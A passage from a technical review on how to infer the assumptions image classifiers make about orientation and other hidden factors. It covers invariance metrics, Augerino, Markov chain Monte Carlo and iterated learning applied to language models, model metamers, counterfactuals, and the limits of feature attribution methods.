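A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it or distinguish invariance from a systematic reversal. Suppose a classifier calls half the tiles "6" and half "9", and always switches its answer after a half-turn. The answers before and after the turn each carry one bit, and each determines the other, so the score is 1, the same as for a classifier that never switches.

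The team tried the test on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A filter that responds to brightness changes from left to right scored 0.195 after a quarter-turn but 1 after a half-turn, which only reverses the sign of its response. A method that checks whether the response stays the same would have reported a large error for the half-turn.

Mutual information breaks down when almost every input has its own representation, as in real networks. Any representation then determines any other, even if someone pairs them at random. For real networks Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They compute the similarity between every pair of images in a layer, do the same for the rotated images, and center both tables of similarities so that a constant shift of the representation has no effect. With K and K′ for the centered tables,

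CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If turning the input only rotates or reflects the representation, the similarities stay the same and CKA is 1. When the representation is a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation. If three images have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the rotated images have −1, −2 and −3, CKA is 1. If the rotated images have 2, 1 and 3, it is 0.25.

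The table compares three of these methods on networks for point clouds, which are sets of points that outline a shape. Lower numbers should mean that a network has learned rotation symmetry better.

| Network | Lie derivative error | LieGG symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.370 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.641 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
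| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

The untrained network gets the best Lie derivative score and the exactly equivariant network gets the worst. The equivariant network scores badly because the comparison assumed that features transform by a rule this network doesn't follow. That problem doesn't arise for class probabilities, because invariance means they don't change.

The untrained network scores well because its features are nearly constant, with derivatives over 700 times smaller than those of the other networks. Kvinge and colleagues found that the same problem can occur with class probabilities. The LieGG scores in this comparison avoid it because Schlesinger and colleagues divide by the largest singular value, which cancels the overall size of the derivatives.

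CKA can also be misleading. It can fall close to zero when a rotation scrambles a representation without losing any information, and it barely drops when aliasing causes damage. In tests on six kinds of task, augmentation raised the last layer's CKA in most cases, but not for colorizing grayscale images.

### Can Augerino's distribution serve as a latent prior?

The methods so far examine a finished network. Augerino, introduced by Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, instead learns during training which augmentations to use. It produces an explicit distribution over transformations, which looks much like a latent prior that someone could inspect directly.

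For rotations, Augerino draws an angle uniformly between −θ and θ and learns the width θ together with the network's weights w. It minimizes

E[ℓ(f_w(gx))] − λθ²

where ℓ is the usual loss, g is the random rotation and λ is a small positive number. The second term rewards wide ranges. Without it the training procedure would have little reason to widen the range, since a network can often fit the training data just as well without any invariance. As long as rotations do no harm, the loss is flat and the reward pushes θ up. When rotations start to turn one class into another, the loss rises sharply and θ stops growing. The user has to supply the family of possible transformations, which for images consisted of shifts, rotations, scalings and shears.

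On randomly rotated digits, Augerino learned the full range of rotations. On a set of faces where the label was the angle of rotation, the range shrank to 0.003 radians. In a third dataset, the label depended on which of two video-game characters was shown and whether it was upright or upside down. The images were tilted by up to 45 degrees from either position, and Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees each way.

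This last result shows why the distribution isn't a latent prior. Suppose the images were tilted by up to s degrees instead. A further rotation by θ doesn't change the class as long as s + θ stays below 90 degrees, where upright turns into upside down. Augerino should therefore learn a range of about 90 − s degrees, which is close to 90 if the characters hardly tilt but only 10 if they tilt by up to 80. So the learned distribution can be wide when the distribution of orientations in the data is narrow, whereas one would expect a latent prior to be narrow too.

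The range of transformations that Augerino learns mostly describes label invariance. A photograph of a mug keeps its label at every angle, so Augerino could learn a uniform distribution over rotations even if every mug in the training data stands upright. Where widening the range doesn't change the training loss, the reward for width determines the learned range, not the data. Benton and colleagues describe the result as the largest augmentations that don't hurt training performance.

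Combining Augerino's distribution of rotations with the orientations in the data helps to work out which latent prior the network was trained on. If tilts in the data are uniform within 45 degrees of upright and Augerino adds a uniform rotation of up to 45 degrees in either direction, the total tilt ranges up to 90 degrees and is most often near zero. But this describes the training inputs, and the trained network may depart from it. Augerino also can't reveal what an existing classifier has learned, because it has to train a new one.

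### Does a learned symmetry carry over?

A classifier may have to extend a symmetry it has learned to larger transformations, unfamiliar images or new classes. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) test the first case. They trained small two-block transformers to classify three-dimensional objects from ten categories, applying only small transformations during training, and then tested the networks on larger ones.

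The transformers extended their invariance to larger rotations, reflections, translations and changes of scale. They performed nearly as well as PointNet, which has special components for aligning objects, and had lower invariance errors on translations. DeepSets, a simpler network, did little better than guessing on large translations. Symmetries that distort angles, such as shearing, were much harder for transformers to learn, even with many augmented copies. Combinations of rotation and translation were also harder than either alone.

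The team looked inside the transformers for an explanation. In a network trained with translations, the attention mechanism, which determines how much each point draws on the others, often focused on a single landmark point. Its output tended to point opposite to the original coordinates, which suggests that the network subtracts the landmark's position. If two points are at 3 and 5 and the first is the landmark, subtraction gives 0 and 2. After a shift of 100, the points are at 103 and 105, and subtraction still gives 0 and 2 if attention picks the same landmark. This would explain how an invariance learned from small shifts can hold for large ones.

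Small networks without the connection that allows this subtraction could not become both accurate and invariant. Santos-Escriche and colleagues have not yet intervened on the mechanism in full networks to confirm that it causes the invariance.

Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images far from the training distribution. The gap was similar for transformers and convolutional networks. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a 2023 study of "genuine" invariance by Moskalev and others also linked errors on inputs far from the training data to symmetries a network had failed to learn.

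Kvinge and colleagues found that networks trained on rotated digits had more invariant representations of unfamiliar images than untrained networks did, and only slightly less invariant ones than networks with built-in equivariance. They call this generalization mild and warn that, on images from a completely different domain, apparent invariance may again be insensitivity.

None of these experiments isolates what happens when some classes appear in every orientation during training and others in only one. Suppose every tile in a training set shows a symbol and a line. Tiles with digits appear at every angle, but tiles with the letter A are always upright. One network might learn to use the line to turn the image upright and then classify the symbol. Another might learn separate patterns for each digit at each angle. Both could have perfect invariance scores on the digits, but only the first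 would reliably recognize an A on its side.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny study an architecture closer to the first network. It is trained on examples of transformed inputs and learns operators that represent the transformations in a latent space. Unlike networks with built-in equivariance, it doesn't require the transformations to be specified in advance. They report that it can classify noisy handwritten digits rotated or translated beyond the range in its training data, but they expect difficulties scaling it to more complex datasets.

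### From invariance to accuracy

Even on familiar images, invariance supports a prediction about accuracy only in combination with other facts. Suppose rotation doesn't change the correct label. A classifier can then be wrong about a rotated picture only if it was wrong about the original or if its answer changed:

error on rotated pictures ≤ error on originals + share of answers that change

If a classifier mislabels 2% of the original pictures and changes its answer on 1% of them when they are rotated, it mislabels at most 3% of the rotated pictures.

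The 1% average counts every rotation equally, so it relies on a uniform distribution of orientations. With eight rotations, all the changes could occur at one angle, where the classifier would change 8% of its answers. If most future pictures are at that angle, the error could be as high as 10%. It is therefore safer to report the result for each rotation separately.

On new kinds of images, both terms may be larger than they were on the training data. The share of answers that change can be measured again without labels, so it is easy to check before deployment, but measuring the error on the originals requires labels. A network that classifies every scan from a new camera as healthy, whichever way up it is, would pass this check because its answer never changes, yet it would miss every patient who is ill.

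## Can the assumption be inferred from a classifier's answers?

An invariance test shows which changes to an input don't affect a classifier's answer, but not how common the classifier implicitly assumes each version of the input to be. One can try to infer that by working backwards from the classifier's answers to a latent prior.

### Fitting a prior to the outputs

Suppose we know p(x|z), the process that turns hidden factors into inputs, and p(y|z), the probability of each label given the hidden factors. For images, the process could be a graphics engine, which is how *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains p(x|z). Replacing p(z) with a candidate prior π(z) in the earlier formula for p(y|x) then gives q_π(y|x), the best possible classifier for that prior.

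The inverse problem is to find the π that brings q_π closest to the classifier under study, measured, for example, by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their outputs on a set of test inputs. Nobody seems to have published this exact procedure for a trained image classifier, so the examples below are invented.

For the tiles without a line, an output of 0.95 fixed only the combined rate of misleading pictures. If the owner of the box knows that the painter misdraws 2% of the digits, then d = 0.02 and

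e(1 − 0.02) + 0.02(1 − e) = 0.05

which gives 0.96e = 0.03, or e ≈ 0.031. The classifier treats 3.1% of digits as upside down.

A well-chosen input can make the prior easier to infer. The optimal classifier that Schaffer and colleagues derive treats every object position as equally likely. To test whether a classifier of this form favors some positions, one could show it an image with a clear object of class A at position 1 and an equally clear object of class B at position 2. If the two classes have the same bias, their scores differ by log w₁ − log w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the prior probabilities of the positions. An output of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B would then mean that the classifier treats objects as three times as common at position 1 as at position 2. But the training images contain only one object each, so a trained network might not follow the formula on an image with two.

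### Why overconfidence corrupts the reading

The calculation for the tiles is sensitive to small errors in the outputs. Suppose a network has learned the right log-odds for e = 0.031, but overfitting inflates them by 20%. Its output rises from 0.95 to 0.97, and the same calculation gives e = 0.009. If overfitting inflates the log-odds by more than about a third, the output exceeds 0.98 and no value of e fits, because misdrawn tiles alone should keep the output below 0.98.

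The network's implicit assumption fell from 3.1% to 0.9% for reasons unrelated to orientation. The change would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about upside-down tiles in the training data or used it to predict the network's answers to other pictures.

Tiles with a line under the digit can show whether the network is overconfident. The line shows which way up the tile is, so only misdrawing limits the confidence, and the right output is 0.98. The overconfident network outputs 0.99. Dividing its log-odds by 1.2 corrects its outputs for tiles with and without a line, provided that the inflation is the same for both. If the misdrawing rate is unknown but the network is well calibrated, its output for tiles with a line gives that rate instead. It can't give both the inflation and the misdrawing rate, because two outputs don't determine three unknowns.

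### What experiments on people add

Psychologists face the same problem with human observers. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (Manning, Naecker and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can't measure an observer's prior directly and have to infer it from behavior. *Bayesian Modeling of Motion Perception using Dynamical Stochastic Textures* (2016) calls this "inverse Bayesian inference" and notes that it needs constraints on both the prior and the likelihood.

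*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) works out when the inference succeeds. In a typical experiment, an observer sees a tilted bar and reports its angle θ. The paper models the observer as having a noisy internal signal, a prior over angles and a loss that grows with some power of the error. If the power is known and the noise is small, enough answers determine both the prior and J(θ), the precision with which the observer senses each angle.

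If the power is unknown and all answers come from one noise level, the prior and the loss can compensate for each other. A prior π₁ with power a fits exactly as well as a prior π₂ with power b when

π₂(θ) ∝ π₁(θ) · J(θ)^((b−a)/4)

Suppose J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. An observer who thinks all angles are equally common and minimizes the squared error then gives the same answers as one who thinks vertical bars are twice as common as diagonal ones and minimizes the fourth power of the error, since 4^(2/4) = 2.

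Testing at several noise levels usually resolves the ambiguity. Experimenters can vary the noise by showing the bar for different lengths of time. In simulations, Hahn and colleagues found that going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials did. In published data with five display times, a nearly uniform prior fit the combined data best, and it matched the distribution of angles the participants had seen. Some models, including a common one for judging time intervals, stay ambiguous at any number of noise levels.

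A classifier that outputs probabilities avoids the problem of confusing the prior with the loss, because it reports its probabilities directly instead of choosing an answer to minimize an unknown penalty. Varying the noise should still help, because the latent prior hardly affects the answer when an image is clear. A test set for the inverse problem should therefore include images with several degrees of blur or noise. The theorems cover reports on a continuous scale, so they don't guarantee that the method works for labels.

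### Sampling from choices

Another approach doesn't fit a prior at all but draws samples from it. Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths proposed it in 2007 under the name Markov chain Monte Carlo with people. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, describe how it works. A participant sees two versions of something, such as two colors, and picks the one that better matches a category c, such as "strawberry". The winner then competes with a new, randomly modified version, and so on for hundreds of rounds. The sequence of winners follows p(x|c), the participant's distribution over versions of the category, if two conditions hold:

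- The procedure is as likely to propose x′ when x is the current version as the other way round.
- The participant picks x′ over x with probability p(x′|c) / [p(x′|c) + p(x|c)], which is known as Barker's rule.

The chain must also run long enough that its starting point no longer affects the results. To see why the rule works, suppose a participant takes 80% of mugs to be upright and 20% to lie on their sides, and always compares one of each. Under Barker's rule, they pick the upright mug 80% of the time. If the chain is at an upright mug in 80% of rounds, it moves from upright to sideways in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of rounds and back in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so the proportions stay the same. If the participant breaks the rule by always picking the likelier mug, the chain gets stuck on upright mugs, and sideways mugs appear to have zero probability.

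Zhu and colleagues used the method to study which colors GPT-4 associates with six objects. For four of the objects, the method's samples were closer to human color choices than samples from three other methods, including asking for a color directly. The agreement was still poor, with distances from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. These distances were probably inflated because each chain had only 500 samples for a grid of 1,800 colors.

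Iterated learning, a related method, draws from a prior by alternating guesses and data. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, asked again, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, and the model assumes that ages are generated the way the experiment generates them, the distribution of answers converges to the model's prior for lifespans.

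They also tested a recovered prior by using it to predict new answers from GPT-4. For questions about how strongly a protein activates a gene, the predictions of a Bayesian model with the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior's typical error was slightly smaller. So the recovered prior is at best a modest improvement over the uniform one.

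The assumption of random draws can fail badly. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to estimate a coin's bias from ten flips, the chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they would if GPT-4 had a prior concentrated on completely biased coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a respondent with no prior could produce the same result by repeating the proportion of heads it has seen. After 3 heads in 10 it answers 30%, and the next ten flips come from a coin with that bias. The number of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts at 3 heads ends at 10 in 30% of cases and at 0 in the rest.

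This explanation is easy to test because it predicts that the result will change with the starting point, whereas a true prior would stay the same. GPT-4o mini's final distribution did change, closely following the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet converged on roughly fair coins from every starting point. On lifespans, all the models Cui and Yu tested gave consistent results, so a model can be suitable for this method on one question but not another. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) avoids the problem for choices between two options by using only a fixed judgment about whether an option passes a threshold, so the model doesn't have to choose at random in the right proportions.

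### Why image classifiers don't fit the scheme

An image classifier doesn't compare two pictures, but a program can easily do so on its behalf. It reads the classifier's probability of "mug" for each picture and picks one at random in proportion. Barker's rule then holds exactly, but for the wrong quantity. The method needs p(x|mug), how common a picture is among mugs, and the classifier outputs p(mug|x), how likely the picture is to show a mug. Bayes' rule connects them:

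p(x|mug) ∝ p(mug|x) p(x)

A classifier does not model p(x), the probability of each input. Suppose it outputs 0.99 for an upright mug and 0.90 for one on its side. A Markov chain that samples these two images in proportion to the outputs spends 0.90/1.89, or 48%, of its time on the sideways mug, even if only 5% of the mugs in the training data lay on their sides. *PriorProbe* (2026) had the same problem with a network that recognizes facial expressions. The network gives only the probability of an emotion for a given face, so the researchers had to use Markov chain Monte Carlo to obtain faces from it. Such samples also depend on which faces the sampler can reach and how densely it covers them.

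Iterated learning suits a classifier better. One could draw a label from the classifier's output, render a new picture with that label, and repeat. If the classifier's outputs follow Bayes' rule for the rendering process, the label frequencies converge to the class frequencies it assumes. But they don't directly show what it assumes about orientation, because it never reports an orientation.

The closest published experiment on images is in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026). It connected four language models that accept pictures to an image generator with ten sliders for each type of image. For faces, the sliders controlled features such as glasses or a smile. In each round, the model saw two images that differed in one slider and chose the better match for a word such as "trustworthy". Each model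 completed ten chains of 2,000 rounds for each word.

Eyeglasses were the strongest feature for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious" faces, and a smile was the strongest for "fun" and "trustworthy" faces. The models agreed fairly well on what makes a photograph look manipulated, but much less on what makes art look cheap or beautiful. Cherep and colleagues got flatter distributions when they instead asked the models to rate or compare images from fixed slider sweeps. Nobody knows the models' real distributions, so this difference doesn't show which result is more accurate.

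It is also doubtful that these distributions are latent priors. A model that picks the better match for "youthful" may favor the most youthful face over the most common youthful face. Barker's rule would then describe the model's preference, and the chain would sample from that preference without revealing how common the model assumes each kind of face to be.

### Inputs a network cannot tell apart

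Other methods create inputs to find out what a network ignores. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some layer of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting from white noise and changing it step by step until its activations matched those of a photograph or a sound clip. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural inputs matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

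People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks, metamers from early layers were easy to recognize, but those from late layers mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on them. Two speech networks gave similar results. Late-layer metamers stayed hard to recognize when networks were trained without labels or on images that discourage reliance on texture. Adversarial training, which uses examples altered to fool the network, made metamers much easier to recognize, though still harder than natural images.

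Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers, so many of these invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. Testing a list of familiar transformations, such as rotations, would not have revealed them. This is the main advantage of metamers over the invariance scores in the previous section.

If a photograph of a bird and a patch of noise have the same representation, the network must give them the same label probabilities. Those probabilities are right for the photograph but wrong for the noise, if such noise ever occurs. A metamer can therefore point to a kind of input that the network implicitly assumes will never occur. It can't show how common the network implicitly assumes different realistic inputs are. Feather and colleagues also warn that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly, so counting how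 often a feature appears among the sampled metamers wouldn't show this either.

Robin Rombach and colleagues (2020) studied the information that a classifier's layer discards by using an invertible network, which can run backwards without losing information. The network splits a full description of an image into the part that the layer keeps and a remainder that follows a fixed Gaussian distribution. Keeping the first part constant while drawing new remainders produces different realistic images that the layer represents in the same way. If a mug appears at many angles in these images, the layer has discarded the angle.

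### Moving through a generator's latent space

Counterfactual images show what happens to a classifier's answer when one feature changes. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) made them with StyleGAN2, which generates a realistic face from a list of random numbers. They trained a small network to change those numbers so that the face gained or lost a chosen attribute, such as a mustache, while staying close to the original.

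They used these pairs to explain a classifier that labels faces "attractive". An attribute's necessity is the probability that changing it makes a positively labeled face lose that label, and its sufficiency is the probability that changing it makes a negatively labeled face gain a positive one. In 200 generated faces, adding baldness or a mustache was most likely to remove the "attractive" label, while adding heavy makeup or making the face younger was most likely to produce it.

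The images often changed in more than one way, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the effects of different attributes well. If adding makeup also makes a face look more feminine, the score for makeup includes the effects of both changes.

Even a perfect counterfactual shows only that a classifier's answer depends on a hidden factor. To infer the classifier's prior over that factor, one would have to return to the inverse problem and use the generator as the known process. One would first have to add blur or noise to the generated images and model how it affects the likelihood.

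### The generator's own prior

The main objection to all methods with a generator is that it has a prior of its own. An invertible network trained only on upright mugs may fill in upright mugs even if the classifier ignores orientation. Sliders have the same problem. Let g(x) be how often random slider settings produce image x, and ℓ(x) the strength of a model's preference for it. The procedure that Cherep and colleagues used then samples images in proportion to

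g(x) exp(ℓ(x))

If half of a slider's range shows upright mugs, a model with no preference still yields upright mugs half the time. Replacing the model's choices with coin flips would measure the slider's contribution, because it makes ℓ constant and leaves only g.

Comparing two models on the same generator removes g, because g cancels when one model's distribution is divided by the other's. For "criminal" faces, Gemini 3 Flash settled at 0.87 on a slider for masculinity and a receding hairline, where 0.5 means no preference. The figure for the four models together was 0.65. All four used the same sliders, so the slider layout can't explain why Gemini differs from the group, though it could explain part of what the models have in common.

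Feather and colleagues avoided the objection by not using a model of natural images, but the resulting metamers look like noise. When they then added a preference for smooth images, one standard network's metamers became easier to recognize, though adversarial training helped more. Smoothness is a much weaker prior than a trained generator, so this result doesn't show how much a generator could make a network's invariances look more natural than they are.

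Alipour and colleagues tested their scores on a classifier whose rule they knew, a weighted sum of attributes. The scores correctly identified attributes with large negative weights, such as baldness, as the ones whose increase most often removed the label. This is evidence that the method can find the right attributes, but the known classifier received the attributes as numbers from another network. A classifier that works directly on pixels might also react to flaws in the generated images. Comparing its outputs on real photographs with its outputs on the generator's copies of them would show how much those flaws matter, but it would not reveal factors that the generator cannot depict.

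## Do attribution and concept explanations reveal the assumption?

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of an ordinary input, or which quantities inside a network, led to the answer. If a classifier recognizes mugs by their handles, for example, it implicitly assumes that handles and mugs occur together. These methods have revealed several assumptions that did not show up in test scores, but they have also missed assumptions that researchers planted deliberately and flagged ones that classifiers did not make.

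### Dividing an answer among the pixels

Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a share of the classifier's output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts at the output and works backward through the layers. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance in the simplest version is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit with relevance 5 receives an input of 4 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 of its relevance back to the first and 1 to the second. The pixels' shares add up to the output, and people usually view them as a heatmap.

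Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to two classifiers of everyday photographs that both recognized horses accurately. The heatmaps of a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. This suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers confirmed it by editing photographs. When they cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

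Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. The grouping showed that the neural network also had a flaw. It recognized some airplanes by the padding added to make photographs square, because that padding was mostly plain blue for airplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

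### Cues that no label taught

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for similar flaws in networks that learn representations without class labels. Others build classifiers on these representations, so one flaw can spread to many classifiers. The researchers measured the similarity of two images by the dot product of their representations, then divided the result among pairs of image regions.

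In a network trained on medical images and captions, two X-rays of COVID-19 patients counted as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network was 88.6% accurate, averaged over the two classes. Its accuracy was only 75.2% on X-rays from the more varied of its two data sources, where it wrongly flagged 40% of those without COVID-19.

Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched photographs of fish by the people in them. When the researchers tested fish classifiers only on photographs with people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Both networks learn by matching different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the center is often enough for a match. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute such effects more to the networks' inductive biases than to the data. But some of the networks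 they compared were also trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes.

Their factory inspection example shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of features. A simple program looked for defects by comparing photographs of products with those of flawless ones. Its pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects. The team then added a step that converts the image into coarse and fine patterns and back again, which left the program's output unchanged but let them divide it among the patterns. This showed that the program relied heavily on very fine patterns unrelated to the defects. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking photographs, which smooths such patterns away, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The program implicitly assumed that images would stay as noisy as before, and pixel heatmaps alone did not make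 this clear.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Concept-based explanation lets the user choose features that are closer to latent variables, such as "striped" or "upright". In TCAV, a widely used method, the user collects examples with and without the concept and fits a linear boundary between their representations in one layer. The direction across the boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. If a step toward "upright" raises the mug score for 90 of 100 mug photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The classifier then treats uprightness as evidence for a mug, but TCAV tests only the concepts the user thinks of.

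In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. When the cue appeared on other images, some networks switched their prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They compared these networks with ones that switched less than 10% of the time.

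Each number in the table compares a network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays and recognizing dog breeds.

| Attribution method | X-rays, network relies on tag | X-rays, network doesn't | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
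| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also to a considerable extent when it did not. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless someone also removes the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

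TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the medically relevant concepts, its scores did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted cue and networks that did not.

In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without an explanation, the median rating for the flawed classifier was 4. Among participants who didn't know about possible cues, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training examples. These explanations may have raised some doubts, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those with TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

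*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation on this task. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave clearly different heatmaps for networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not. But someone with a single classifier has no sound one to compare it with, and a heatmap of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

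### What an attribution depends on

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For feature j out of p features, it is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (p−|T|−1)! / p!] · [v(T with j) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of other features. The value v(T) is the classifier's average output when the features in T keep their values and the rest vary as they do in some background data. The method is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much feature j changes the average output, and averaging that change over every possible order.

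Attributions can depend on the background data. Suppose a classifier for the numbered tiles outputs +1 for "6" and −1 for "9", and uses the line under the digit to turn the picture upright before reading it. If the background data contain equally many 6s and 9s, all upright, then for an upright 6, revealing the shape changes the average output from 0 to 1 and revealing the line changes nothing, whichever is revealed first. The shape gets an attribution of 1 and the line gets 0. A classifier that ignores the line would get the same attributions, although the two classifiers give opposite answers for every upside-down tile. If half the background tiles were upside down, revealing the shape alone would not change the average output, and the first classifier's attributions would be ½ for the shape and ½ for the line.

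If the background data contain no upside-down tiles, the attributions don't reveal what the classifier assumes about them. The user can fix this by adding some, but only if they already suspect that orientation matters.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

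- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output for this input minus the average output for the background data.
- Linearity: if the classifier just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effect of each feature along a straight path from a background input to the actual one.

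The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. It assumes that some background data lie outside the range of those changes, and that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behavior the user asks about with simple, piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption.

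A classifier with one feature shows why these assumptions are enough. The input is 0, and the only background point is 1. By completeness, the attribution must equal f(0) − f(1). One classifier's output falls steadily from 0 at the input to −1 at the background point. Another's also starts at 0, but rises until the feature reaches 0.2 and then falls to −1. Both get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in the feature lowers the first classifier's output and raises the second's.

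The theorem says that for any two such behaviors and any rule for deciding between them from the attributions alone,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing the second, whichever classifier the user has. Deciding by coin toss also gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1.

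This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would change when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the classifier's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so a heatmap might still be able to identify a whole region, such as the source tag.

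The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods work for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also change the feature directly and see what happens. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

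With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 trials give a probability above 90%.

More detailed attributions can avoid some of these problems, but they quickly become too long to read. Jessica, who writes for a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg discussed Shapley values that also cover combinations of features. These values represent a classifier faithfully if they include combinations as large as its largest interaction between features. But 20 features have more than a million possible combinations, and an image has thousands of pixels.

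*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no importance ranking can include them all, be faithful to each classifier and stay the same across equally good classifiers. If one classifier relies on a tag and another on a watermark that always accompanies it, faithful rankings of the two must differ. This is a problem for anyone using rankings to learn about the data, but a ranking meant to show what one particular classifier assumes should change when the classifier does.

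### Features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders look for useful concepts without a list from the user. They break down the activations x in part of a network into

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

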